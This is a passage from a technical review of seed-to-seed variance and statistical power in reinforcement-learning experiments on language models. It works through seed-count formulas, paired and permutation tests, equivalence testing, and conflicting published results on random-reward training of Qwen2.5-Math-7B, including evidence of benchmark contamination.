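| Mao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Random rewards, random tokens alone | Arithmetic, greedy | 8 | As above | 2.6 |
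| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Qwen3.6 35B | Imitation of worked examples | Greek reasoning, greedy | 3 | Data order, adapters | 4.4 |

The last row comes from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), which studies supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given answers and receives no reward. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation across seeds is 2.3 to 27.7 points, even if the scores are normally distributed.

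The paper describes training variance as roughly twice the sampling error from the choice of 1,000 test questions, which it puts at ±3.4 points. The three runs span 7.7 points, or 2.3 times that margin. If the margin is a 95% interval, the sampling standard deviation is 1.7 points. The standard deviation across training runs is then 2.5 times as large, and the variance is about six times as large.

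The low run failed mostly in two ways. It gave no answer in the requested form for 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other runs, and it scored about 20 points lower on logic questions. Other properties barely changed with the seed. All three models consistently reasoned in Greek, with median lengths of 132 to 152 words. The spread in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the spread of other outcomes from the same runs.

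Many reinforcement learning papers rely on three runs per arm. In *Residual Advantage*, Chen and Pang (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters using GRPO and a related algorithm, REINFORCE++. When they added token-by-token guidance from a larger model, the three-run mean improved in all 24 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks.

The 24 successes come from four pairs of arms with three runs in each arm. They are not independent, because the same trained models supply the scores on three benchmarks and two metrics. The smallest gain in average accuracy over the three benchmarks is 1.7 points, for the 4B model trained with GRPO. With three independent runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is 0.82 times the run-to-run standard deviation, so a 1.7-point gain is at least two standard errors only if that standard deviation is about 1.1 points or less. If it were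 4.4 points, as in the Greek study, the gain would be about half a standard error.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Mao and colleagues use four responses to one question for each update, while Chen and Pang sample eight responses to each of 128 questions for a GRPO batch. Averaging over 128 questions instead of one would by itself divide the standard deviation of a random gradient by about 11. The final scores need not become steadier by the same factor, because AdamW rescales its steps. Still, very small batches are a likely reason for the large spread in the OLMo-2 experiments.

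Small experiments on this question are unreliable, as a comparison of group sizes shows. In the earlier study by Mao and colleagues, five of 15 random-reward runs with groups of four gained more than 10 points, but none of 15 with groups of eight did. In their exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, the corresponding rates had been almost the same, at 11.4% and 10.9%.

Runs have less time to diverge when training is shorter. The majority-answer training of Gkountouras and colleagues takes roughly a dozen optimizer steps. The OLMo-2 runs take 500 steps, and many of their largest gains and losses come late.

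But distance alone does not determine the spread. In the random-token experiments, Mao and colleagues trained the last mid-training checkpoint under 32 seeds with the mathematics instruction and 32 without it. The trained part of the adapters had a similar average size in both conditions, 2.10 with the instruction and 2.30 without, but the standard deviation of the final scores was 16.2 points with the instruction and 1.7 without. With the instruction, half of the runs moved by more than 10 points, four upwards and twelve downwards. The updates evidently changed behaviour that matters for arithmetic when the instruction was present and barely affected it otherwise.

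The seed changed the data order in the Greek study but not in the OLMo-2 experiments, where it changed the responses and coin flips. Both studies used LoRA, so neither measures the spread between seeds when training updates all the weights. Neither varied one source of randomness at a time. An experimenter could do this by training several models with the same initial adapters and different coin flips, then several with the same coin flips and different initial adapters.

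Greedy decoding can turn a small difference between runs into a large one. Suppose a model has two ways of starting a solution, one that always leads to the right answer and one that never does. If one run gives the good start a probability of 45% and another gives it 55%, their sampled accuracies are 45% and 55%, but their greedy accuracies are 0% and 100%. This effect could explain some of the gap between the two humps, and repeated sampling from the final models would test whether it does.

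Scores also depend on the required answer format. All 15 mid-training random-reward runs that ended at 50% or above fell below 50% when Mao and colleagues required the answer on a separate line in the requested form, and eleven scored zero. One model that had trained on general-knowledge questions correctly worked out $60 in change but omitted the answer marker. The upper hump therefore reflects correct numbers in the output, but not a general improvement in following the task's instructions.

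### Do random-reward arms vary more than true-reward arms?

At mid-training checkpoints, the random arm has the larger standard deviation in 11 of 12 cases, while at pretraining checkpoints the correct-reward arm has the larger one in 19 of 25. The two stages differ because scores near 0% or 100% have little room to vary. From most mid-training checkpoints, correct rewards bring every run close to 100%, while the random arm's scores spread widely below that. During most of pretraining, random rewards leave every run near 0%, while correct rewards succeed under some seeds and fail under others.

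Comparing arms with similar average scores removes much of this effect. Random rewards at the first mid-training checkpoint gave a mean of 40.3% and a standard deviation of 33.0 points. Correct rewards at the second checkpoint gave a mean of 41.3% and a standard deviation of 32.9 points. The four correct-reward runs there ended at 22.5%, 25.5%, 26.5% and 90.5%, so again no run ended near the mean.

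Runs with correct rewards usually end with either a high or a low score. Of the 100 correct-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints, 65 ended at 50% or above, 33 at 20% or below and only two in between. This split also appears among runs from the same checkpoint, so it isn't only a result of pooling early and late checkpoints. At one checkpoint the scores were 9.5%, 18.0%, 19.0% and 79.0%, and at another they were 8.0%, 75.0%, 85.0% and 88.0%.

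The programming experiments offer some evidence that random rewards add variation. All 16 runs trained with correct rewards from the four mid-training checkpoints scored between 16.5% and 27.0%, far below the 100% limit. The random arm still had the larger standard deviation at three of the four checkpoints, for example 6.6 points against 3.2 at the first. At two of those three, however, a single run accounts for nearly all of the random arm's spread.

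Random arms may also stay unstable for longer than arms with correct rewards. Correct rewards produce fewer active groups as the model learns the task, so the updates fade, while fair-coin rewards keep 87.5% of groups of four active throughout. A random-reward run that reaches a high score therefore keeps receiving updates that can undo the gain. This happened in the 20 mid-training runs that passed 50% in some test but ended below it.

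Results can also vary widely between runs with a correct reward. In the earlier study by Mao and colleagues, four of five correct-reward runs from the last mid-training checkpoint ended between 98% and 100%, and the fifth ended at 21.5%. The first three of those runs all reached at least 98%, so an experimenter who stopped there would have reported a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

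## How many seeds a comparison needs

The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on the spread between runs and the smallest difference worth detecting. Years before the work on language models, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. A test comparing the groups' learning curves gave p = 0.0016, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups come from the same distribution.

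That p-value deserves little weight, because a test over whole learning curves uses many correlated points from each run. An exact permutation test on ten final scores cannot give a p-value below 0.008. Tests on final scores can also produce false positives. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two copies of the same program, with five seeds each, and found p = 0.031. Their tutorial explains how to choose the number of seeds in advance.

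*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends that studies with only a few runs report intervals and robust averages such as the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of the scores. This limits the influence of an unusual run, but in a random-reward arm the rare high runs may be the finding. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, two of the 32 runs at the last mid-training checkpoint ended above 75%, and the interquartile mean would discard both.

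### The formula for seeds per arm

Suppose each arm has n independent runs and the scores in both arms have standard deviation σ. The difference between the two arm means then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at significance level α declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds z_{α/2} standard errors, where z_q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q. To pass this threshold with probability 1 − β, the true difference Δ must be z_{α/2} + z_β standard errors. Solving for n gives

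n = 2(z_{α/2} + z_β)² σ² / Δ²

Here α is the chance of a false positive when the arms have equal means, β is the chance of missing a true difference of size Δ, and 1 − β is the power. With the usual 5% test and 80% power, z_{α/2} is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84, so n is about 15.7 × σ²/Δ², and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many seeds.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) uses the same formula with a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. The table adds a case with a standard deviation of 1 point and a correction for small samples.

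| True difference | σ = 5, normal formula | σ = 5, t correction | σ = 1, normal formula | σ = 1, t correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 per arm | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 points | 44 | 45 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 points | 99 | 100 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 point | 393 | 394 | 16 | 17 |

The correction is necessary because the experimenter estimates σ from the same few runs. The test statistic then follows a t distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. The correction adds about one seed per arm in large experiments and up to two in the smallest ones in the table. The table's first row lists a single run only because the normal formula treats σ as known, and one run per arm gives no estimate of σ.

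*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) used simulations to estimate how many seeds are needed. For a difference of one standard deviation, it reports close to 20 seeds, which roughly agrees with the 17 calculated here. For a difference of two standard deviations, it reports slightly more than ten, while the t calculation gives six. The paper's figures summarise several tests, which may explain the gap.

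With three runs per arm and σ = 5, a t test detects a true 5-point difference only 16% of the time. Verma's book describes a 5-point gain as defensible at three seeds in a caption, but its own formula gives 16 seeds. Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. If the runs estimate σ correctly, the observed gap must exceed 11.3 points to be significant, so a significant result would overstate the true 5-point effect by more than a factor of two.

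### Estimating the spread before the experiment

The σ in the formula is the standard deviation between independent runs. Verma warns against two common substitutes, the variation between checkpoints of one run and the sampling error of the test set. The standard deviation of final scores across repeated runs already includes evaluation noise, so it needs no separate noise term if the main experiment uses the same number of answers per question.

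A small pilot can give a badly wrong estimate of σ. For normally distributed scores, five pilot runs give a 95% interval for σ from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The required number of seeds grows with σ², so it could be anywhere from about a third to eight times the calculated number. With twenty pilot runs, the required number is between 0.6 and 2.1 times the calculated one. In an example from Colas and colleagues, an unlucky five-run pilot understates σ by 40%, so the experimenter plans seven seeds per arm when a one-sided test needs 17. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more seeds in the main experiment than the formula gives.

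The same problem appeared in the benchmark study *CRAX* (2026). On two of its eight simulated control tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

Reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs. Verma reports that training with weights compressed to four bits had about a third of the seed-to-seed standard deviation of ordinary 16-bit training, which cut the required seeds from 56 to about seven. But compression changes what the experiment measures. Verma later retracted a claim, based on one seed, that four-bit training matched 16-bit training in quality. In a reward-control experiment, both arms would need the same compression, and the result would apply to compressed training.

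### When one arm varies more than the other

If the arms have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the variance of the difference with n runs per arm is (σ₁² + σ₂²)/n, and the formula becomes

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ²

When the two arms have different standard deviations, a fixed total of runs should be split unequally. The variance of the estimated difference in means, σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂, is smallest when n₁/n₂ = σ₁/σ₂, so each arm should get runs in proportion to its standard deviation.

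Suppose a random-reward arm has a standard deviation of 9 points, the real-reward arm has 3, and the experimenter wants to detect a 5-point difference. Equal arms need 29 runs each, or 58 in all. Using 34 random-reward runs and 12 real-reward runs reduces the total to 46. The t correction adds a few runs to both designs.

Allocating runs in proportion to each arm's standard deviation is risky when the standard deviations are estimated from only a few runs. At the first mid-training checkpoint of Mao and colleagues, this rule would give the correct-reward arm about one run in 56. But at the next checkpoint, that arm varied as much as the random arm had at the first. A safer design gives each arm at least five runs and allocates only the rest by estimated standard deviation.

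Welch's t-test suits arms with unequal spread. It divides the difference in means by √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the observed standard deviations, and reduces the degrees of freedom when the noisier arm dominates that sum. Colas and colleagues recommended it over bootstrap intervals in 2018. In their 2019 simulations, however, tests of the mean, including Welch's, gave false positives about 10% of the time when one arm had a normal distribution and the other a skewed one with twice the standard deviation, even with large samples.

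Switching to a rank-based test does not solve this. When both arms had bimodal distributions and one had twice the spread of the other, the Mann-Whitney test's false-positive rate exceeded 10% at every sample size. Scores in random-reward arms can have this shape, so a plot of the individual scores should accompany any test.

### More runs or more answers

As shown earlier, seed variance and evaluation noise contribute separately to the variance of an arm's mean over n runs with k answers per question:

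Var = σ_seed²/n + σ_eval²/(nk)

If a training run costs c_run and one pass through the benchmark costs c_eval, the variance for a given budget is smallest at

k = (σ_eval / σ_seed) × √(c_run / c_eval)

For example, if σ_seed is 3 points, σ_eval is 5 points, each run takes 100 GPU-hours and each pass takes one GPU-hour, the best k is about 17. The table compares ways to use up to 1,000 GPU-hours on each arm.

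| Runs per arm | Answers per question | GPU-hours per arm | Standard error of the gap between arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 909 | 2.7 points |
| 9 | 11 | 999 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 25 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 900 | 1,000 | 4.2 |

The optimum is broad, so a rough estimate of the compute requirements is enough. Going from one answer to 11 takes little extra compute and removes much of the noise. Beyond about 25 answers, improving the evaluation further uses compute that would help more if it went to additional training runs.

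The best split between seeds and repeated evaluations also depends on the metric. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small agents with and without memory in a grid world, using 30 seeds per type, and re-evaluated every trained agent three times. For final success rates, most of the variance lay between seeds, so averaging three evaluations lowered the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had acquired the task, 76% of the variance was evaluation noise, and three evaluations cut the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap from 93 to 46.

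### Pairing arms by seed

An experimenter can run both arms under the same seeds and analyse the difference within each pair. If the paired scores have correlation ρ, the variance of one difference is

σ_D² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

and the experiment needs (z_{α/2} + z_β)² σ_D² / Δ² pairs. With equal spreads and ρ = 0.5, this is half as many runs as independent arms need.

The saving depends on how much the seed still determines after the arms diverge. Two arms with the same seed start with the same initial adapters, question order and first batch of responses. After the first update the models differ, so they sample different responses even if the random number generator is in the same state. From then on, the arms mainly share the question order.

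In published results, the benefit of sharing seeds between arms ranges from large to none. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with VEPO, a variant that aims to improve exploration, using three shared seeds. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) also uses three shared seeds to compare GRPO with Cue-GRPO, which shifts credit towards rarer correct solutions. The fourth column below shows the spread expected if the arms were independent.

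| Comparison | Seeds | Standard deviation of each arm | Difference if independent | Observed paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity*, 1.5B model | 3 | 0.46 and 0.60 points | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity*, 7B model | 3 | 0.44 and 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, single-answer accuracy | 3 | 0.57 and 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Reveron-Fonseca, agents with and without memory | 30 | 8.7 and 8.2 | 12.0 | about 11.7 |

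The implied correlations are 0.98, 0.81, −1.00 and about 0.05. Only the last comes from enough seeds to be informative, and in that case pairing barely reduced the number of seeds needed. Sharing coin flips and responses also didn't help much in the 16 replicates of Mao and colleagues.

With n runs per arm, pairing reduces the t test's degrees of freedom from 2n − 2 to n − 1, which matters when n is small. For three runs per arm with equal spreads, the paired interval is narrower only if the correlation ρ between paired scores exceeds about 0.58. With ten runs per arm, the threshold falls to about 0.14. The experimenter should choose the paired or unpaired analysis before seeing the scores, since picking the one with the smaller p-value raises the false-positive rate.

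Sharing seeds between arms is still a sensible default because it takes no extra compute and prevents a lucky data order from favoring one arm. It justifies planning fewer runs only once a pilot shows a positive correlation between the arms' results.

### What few seeds cannot show

A permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the reward made no difference, every way of dividing the scores between the two arms would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of divisions whose difference in means is at least as large as the observed one. For paired scores, the test flips the signs of the differences within pairs instead. The number of possible divisions limits how small the p-value can be, however large the gap between the arms.

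| Design | Possible divisions or sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs against 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 3 pairs | 8 | 0.25 |
| 5 pairs | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 pairs | 64 | 0.031 |

Three runs per arm cannot reach the 5% level with an exact two-sided test. A t test can, because it also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which three runs are too few to check. For example, Cue-GRPO beat GRPO by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points under its three seeds when a question counted as solved if any of 256 answers was right. For these differences, a paired t test gives p = 0.031, while the exact sign-flip test gives p = 0.25.

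Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few seeds. With four seeds, a simple bootstrap interval for a mean is only about half as wide as the t interval, because the four scores understate the spread and the bootstrap does not correct for this. In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs. Gao reports a bootstrap interval of 17.5 to 19.8 points for the benefit of a verifier, based on four simulated seeds. A t interval would run from about 16.5 to 20.8, which still excludes zero, but the t interval for a smaller effect might not.

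The same guide warns against using permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, because its simulations gave too many false positives with fewer than five. An exact permutation test cannot exceed its nominal false-positive rate when the two distributions are identical, so the excess probably comes from the approximation in the guide's code. Even an exact test can give too many false positives when the arms have equal means but different spreads, because the scores are then not interchangeable.

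Counts of successful runs are even less informative. If none of eight runs succeeds, the 95% interval for the true success rate extends to 37%, which is 1 − 0.025^(1/8). An experimenter needs 36 runs without a success to bring the upper limit down to 10%. At each of the 25 pretraining checkpoints of Mao and colleagues, none of the eight random-reward runs reached 50%, so the results at any single checkpoint are compatible with a one-third chance of reaching it. Pooling the checkpoints gives 200 runs without a success and an upper limit of 1.8%, if the runs are independent and share one success rate.

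Comparing two arms by success counts also takes many runs. If one arm succeeds in four of eight runs and the other in none of eight, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.077, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. Detecting a true difference between success rates of 50% and 25% takes about 55 runs per arm.

### Showing that a reward is no better than random

Finding no significant difference between a real reward and a random one does not show that the two are equivalent, though researchers sometimes conclude that it does. Suppose each arm has three runs, the standard deviation is 5 points and the real arm leads by 1 point. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −10.3 to 12.3 points, so the real reward could add ten points or have no effect.

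An equivalence test assumes that two arms differ by enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Before training, the experimenter sets a margin δ, the largest difference too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least δ in either direction. To conclude that the arms are equivalent, two one-sided tests at the 5% level must reject both possibilities, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly between −δ and δ.

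The weaker claim that a real reward is no better than random by more than δ needs only the upper one-sided test. If the true difference is zero, the seeds per arm for 80% power are

- 2(z_α + z_{β/2})² σ²/δ² for equivalence in both directions;
- 2(z_α + z_β)² σ²/δ² for the one-sided claim.

With σ = 5 points and the normal approximation, this gives the following numbers.

| Margin δ | Equivalent within δ | Real reward better by less than δ |
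|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 18 per arm | 13 |
| 3 points | 48 | 35 |
| 2 points | 108 | 78 |

These are the most favourable cases. If the real reward is truly better by 2.5 points and the margin is 5, the one-sided claim needs 50 seeds per arm instead of 13. With three runs per arm, an observed difference of zero supports only margins of at least 1.7σ, which is 8.7 points here.

The margin should depend on the question, and one option is to set it as a share of the real reward's gain. In the experiment by Xin and colleagues on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers added 16.4 points. A claim that a control retains at least 80% of that gain therefore needs a margin of 3.3 points, which is 20% of 16.4. The claim also requires evidence that the real reward works in this set-up, because two arms that both fail to learn will be equivalent within almost any margin.

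It helps to fix a minimum effect size as well as a significance level. Before the main runs, Reveron-Fonseca set a minimum advantage of 15 points for an agent with memory over an equally large agent with a clock but no memory. The measured advantage was 3.3 points (95% interval 0.9 to 6.0, corrected p = 0.041). Reveron-Fonseca counted the hypothesis as unsupported because the advantage, though statistically significant, was below the minimum.

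### Several control arms and a fixed stopping step

With several control arms, whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. Claiming that the real reward beats at least one of m controls involves m tests, each of which could give a false positive. Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which tests each comparison at α/m. For three controls and a true difference of one standard deviation, this raises the number of seeds needed per arm from 16 to 21.

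Holm's method gives the same protection with more power. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. With few runs, an exact test may be unable to produce a p-value small enough to pass the first step. With three controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.017, which requires at least five runs per arm.

A claim that the real reward beats every control needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because each comparison must succeed on its own. This is the usual claim when the controls represent rival explanations such as format, length and noise. Requiring every comparison to succeed lowers the overall power, however. With 80% power in each of four comparisons, the chance that all four succeed could be as low as 41%. Planning for 95% power in each guarantees at least 80% overall and takes 26 seeds per arm for a difference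 of one standard deviation.

Every control is compared with the same real arm, so extra runs of the real arm make all the comparisons more precise. When there are m controls and all arms have the same spread, the most efficient design gives the real arm √m times as many runs as each control, or twice as many when there are four controls.

The experimenter should also fix the step at which the methods are compared. Verma describes a comparison of methods for stabilising a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only part of the network. One method had the highest validation accuracy at step 40, while another had the highest training reward over 100 steps. An experimenter who chose the metric and step afterwards could name either as the winner. The choice matters even more for random-reward arms, since more than twice as many mid-training runs passed 50% in at least one test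 as finished above 50%.

The plan should also state the number of seeds, and the experimenter should run them all unless the significance threshold is corrected for repeated testing. A researcher who tests after four seeds and adds four more each time the result is not significant, up to 20, makes up to five tests. If the arms are equal, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14% rather than the intended 5%. Using a threshold of 0.016 for each test brings the chance back to 5%.

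### What three runs per arm can support

Three runs per arm can still support claims about large differences. If scores are normally distributed, a t test on that many runs has 80% power when the true difference is 3.1 standard deviations, which is 15 points if σ = 5 and 3 points if σ = 1. If σ is already known from many runs of the same set-up, a test using that fixed value has the same power at 2.3 standard deviations. Taking σ from a different model or benchmark would make this test unreliable, because the spread differs so much between experiments.

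*AdaC-GRPO* (2026), which trains models on visual Sudoku puzzles, uses repeated runs to support its reported gain of 17.6 points over a method called AdaRFT on the hardest group of puzzles. The new method's accuracy on that group was 21.9%, 20.7% and 21.1% under three seeds, a spread far smaller than the gain. But the repeated runs cover only the new method and plain GRPO, so the comparison assumes that AdaRFT's accuracy doesn't vary much more from seed to seed than theirs. Two more runs of AdaRFT would have tested this.

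Papers often report that the ranking held under all three seeds. *DAGent* (2026), a study of research agents, reports this on three benchmarks, with standard deviations below 1.6 points. *FlowCred* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain in all three training runs of a video generator. If two arms are equally good, one or the other will win under all three seeds a quarter of the time. Several benchmarks add less evidence than they seem to, as in the 24 comparisons of Chen and Pang. The size of the gains relative to their spread is more informative than the number of wins.

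Claims that something can happen need fewer runs than claims about averages. Mao and colleagues report that two OLMo-2 checkpoints both start at 3.5% on arithmetic, but their best runs with correct rewards reach 8.5% and 55%. One run at 55% shows that the second checkpoint can reach that accuracy, if the test is sound. Four runs from the first checkpoint are too few to rule out the same result, because with no successes in four, the true chance of a run reaching 55% could be as high as 60%.

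Three runs per arm are too few to show that two rewards are equivalent, that a 2-point gain is real when σ is 5, or that a method is stable. A group limited to three runs per arm may benefit most from testing fewer arms. A real reward and four controls with three runs each take 15 training runs. With the same number of runs, the group could run the real reward and the most informative control seven times each, with one run left over. This would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 3.1 to 1.6 standard deviations.

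## Published comparisons that disagree about random rewards

Four research groups have trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and their results range from a large gain to a loss. The table lists the results in dispute. Only Chen and colleagues report the number of runs for a main result (six). Shao, Wu, Chen and their colleagues use a fair coin flip as the control reward. RLOO and REBEL are alternatives to GRPO that do not clip.

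| Study | Model | Algorithm | Seeds per arm | Test | Result with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | Not stated | MATH-500 | +21.4 points (correct rewards: +29.1) |
| Shao and colleagues | Six Llama and OLMo-2 models | GRPO | Not stated | MATH-500 | Little gain, or a loss |
| Oertell and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | At least two, total not stated | MATH | Up under one seed, down under another |
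| Oertell and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLOO, REBEL | Not stated | MATH | Flat |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | Not stated in the main text | MATH-500 | Clear gain |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | Not stated in the main text | New arithmetic problems | No reliable gain |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | Six in the summary | MATH-500 | Often up without clipping, sometimes down with it |
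| Chen and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GRPO | Six in the summary | MATH-500 | Gain similar to Qwen2.5-Math-7B |

### The original result and its earlier versions

Shao and colleagues trained ten models on the questions collected for DeepScaleR and changed only the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, gained from random rewards. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also gained, but only after about 100 steps. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The evidence for the random-reward effect therefore comes from two of the ten models, both with extra mathematical training.

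The description of the training setup doesn't state the number of seeds. The final scores are averaged over ten training steps, which is no substitute for running more seeds. The random arm for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was repeated with several seeds, and an appendix reports consistent gains when clipping is on, but it doesn't state how many seeds were used. Each run took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so ten seeds for each of two arms would take about 3,840 GPU-hours.

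The published gains also changed between versions. Interconnects listed one set of figures when the work first came out, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who rechecked seven papers on reinforcement learning for language models, quote a different set. The table compares both with the June 2025 paper.

| Reward | Gain in the newsletter post | Gain quoted by Chandak and colleagues | Gain in the June 2025 paper |
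|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 24.6 | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 23.2 | 26.5 | 27.1 |
| Correct answer to a single training question | 21.4 | 24.4 | 26.0 |
| Incorrect labels | 21.2 | 24.6 | 24.1 |
| Random | 15.8 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Format | 19.8 | 16.4 | 13.8 |

The June paper gives no reason for the changes, and the February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues keeps the figures of 21.4 and 29.1. The gap between correct and random rewards is fairly stable, at 8.8, 7.4 and 7.7 points. The two weakest rewards switched places, with format 4.0 points ahead of random in the newsletter and 7.6 points behind it in the paper.

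The choice of training step may account for some of the disagreement. The paper also gives single-pass scores at step 150, when the format arm (71.4%) was ahead of the random arm (65.0%). By step 300 the order had reversed, with random at 70.8% and format at 63.2%. But an earlier step cannot explain all the differences. At step 150 the gain from random rewards was 15.6 points, close to the newsletter's 15.8, but the gain from correct answers was already 28.8 points, compared with 24.6 in the newsletter.

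### Opposite results from the same algorithm

Oertell and colleagues started from the same model and found that GRPO with random rewards raised accuracy considerably under one seed and lowered it under another. With RLOO and REBEL, accuracy stayed flat under random rewards and rose only with correct ones. They attribute this difference between the algorithms to clipping and normalization, which is also how they explain the drift in their bandit experiment.

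RLOO makes a useful comparison because its advantages are so similar to GRPO's. It subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group:

A_i = r_i − (1/(G − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} r_j = (G/(G − 1)) × (r_i − mean)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the GRPO advantage without division by the standard deviation. When rewards are assigned by a fair coin, that standard deviation is close to 0.5 in most large groups, so GRPO's advantages are roughly twice as large. AdamW would cancel most of this difference. If the other settings were equal, clipping would then be the main remaining difference between the two algorithms.

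But RLOO's updates are random too, so the scores of its individual runs should also wander. Flat curves mean either that the scores wandered little at these settings or that the few runs happened not to move far. If, for example, half of all runs stayed near their starting score whatever the algorithm, two RLOO runs and two REBEL runs would all stay flat 6% of the time, which is unlikely but not negligible.

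The GRPO result fits a random walk better than a systematic effect. If training pushed the model towards its existing habits, the result should move in the same direction under both seeds, because both runs start from the same model. Instead, it rose under one seed and fell under the other, which suggests that noise was larger than any systematic effect.

The settings also differ from those of Shao and colleagues. Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, trained on MATH instead of the DeepScaleR questions, cut the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁷, and used batches of 64 instead of 128. With AdamW, the lower learning rate makes each step about five times smaller. The two studies don't show which of these changes mattered, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the results are not directly comparable.

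According to *Checking the Checkers*, Lv and colleagues studied noisy checkers by training Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversing the reward on a fixed share of questions. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 still reached 72.0%, against 75.9% with none reversed. With half reversed, the model did not learn. Rewards reversed on half the questions carry no information about correctness on average, like coin flips, but they are consistent within each question, so this control differs from random rewards. The result still agrees with Shao and colleagues' finding that random rewards gave no clear gain in general-purpose Qwen2.5 models.

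### Memorised questions and a clean benchmark

Wu and colleagues repeated the original experiment and confirmed its main contrast between models. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct little or no benefit. The instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model gained only slightly.

The researchers suspected contamination, meaning that the benchmark's questions were in the model's original training data. To test this, they gave each model the first 60% of every question and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

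| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark newer than the models, these figures fell to 2.0% and 1.0%.

The completion test is the strongest piece of evidence in the dispute. It involves no training, so training seeds cannot affect it, and the 50.8-point difference in completion rates is about 21 standard errors. The test shows that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen many of the questions, but not that memory causes the gain from random rewards.

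For that, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a set of randomly generated arithmetic expressions that need between 1 and 20 steps. They trained on 700 expressions and tested on 300, once with 5-step problems and once with 10-step problems. The answers often have many decimal places, so an exact match is rare. The correct-reward arm therefore received a graded reward for an answer a when the true value is b:

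r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.5 to a problem whose true value is 100 earns about 0.75. Performance rose steadily with this reward. With random rewards, training was unstable. The 5-step problems showed at most a small gain, which Wu and colleagues attribute to learning the answer format, and it faded on the 10-step problems.

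They conclude that contamination explains the original result, but the clean experiment changed more than contamination. It replaced the training questions as well as the test, moved from worded problems to bare arithmetic, and gave the correct arm a graded reward while the random arm kept its coin-flip reward. Any of these changes could alter how random updates affect the model. A cleaner test would keep the original training run and change only the benchmark, using new questions in the style of MATH-500. The AIME 2025 results of Shao and colleagues come close to this design. Most of the gain from random and incorrect rewards disappeared there too, but that benchmark is also much harder.

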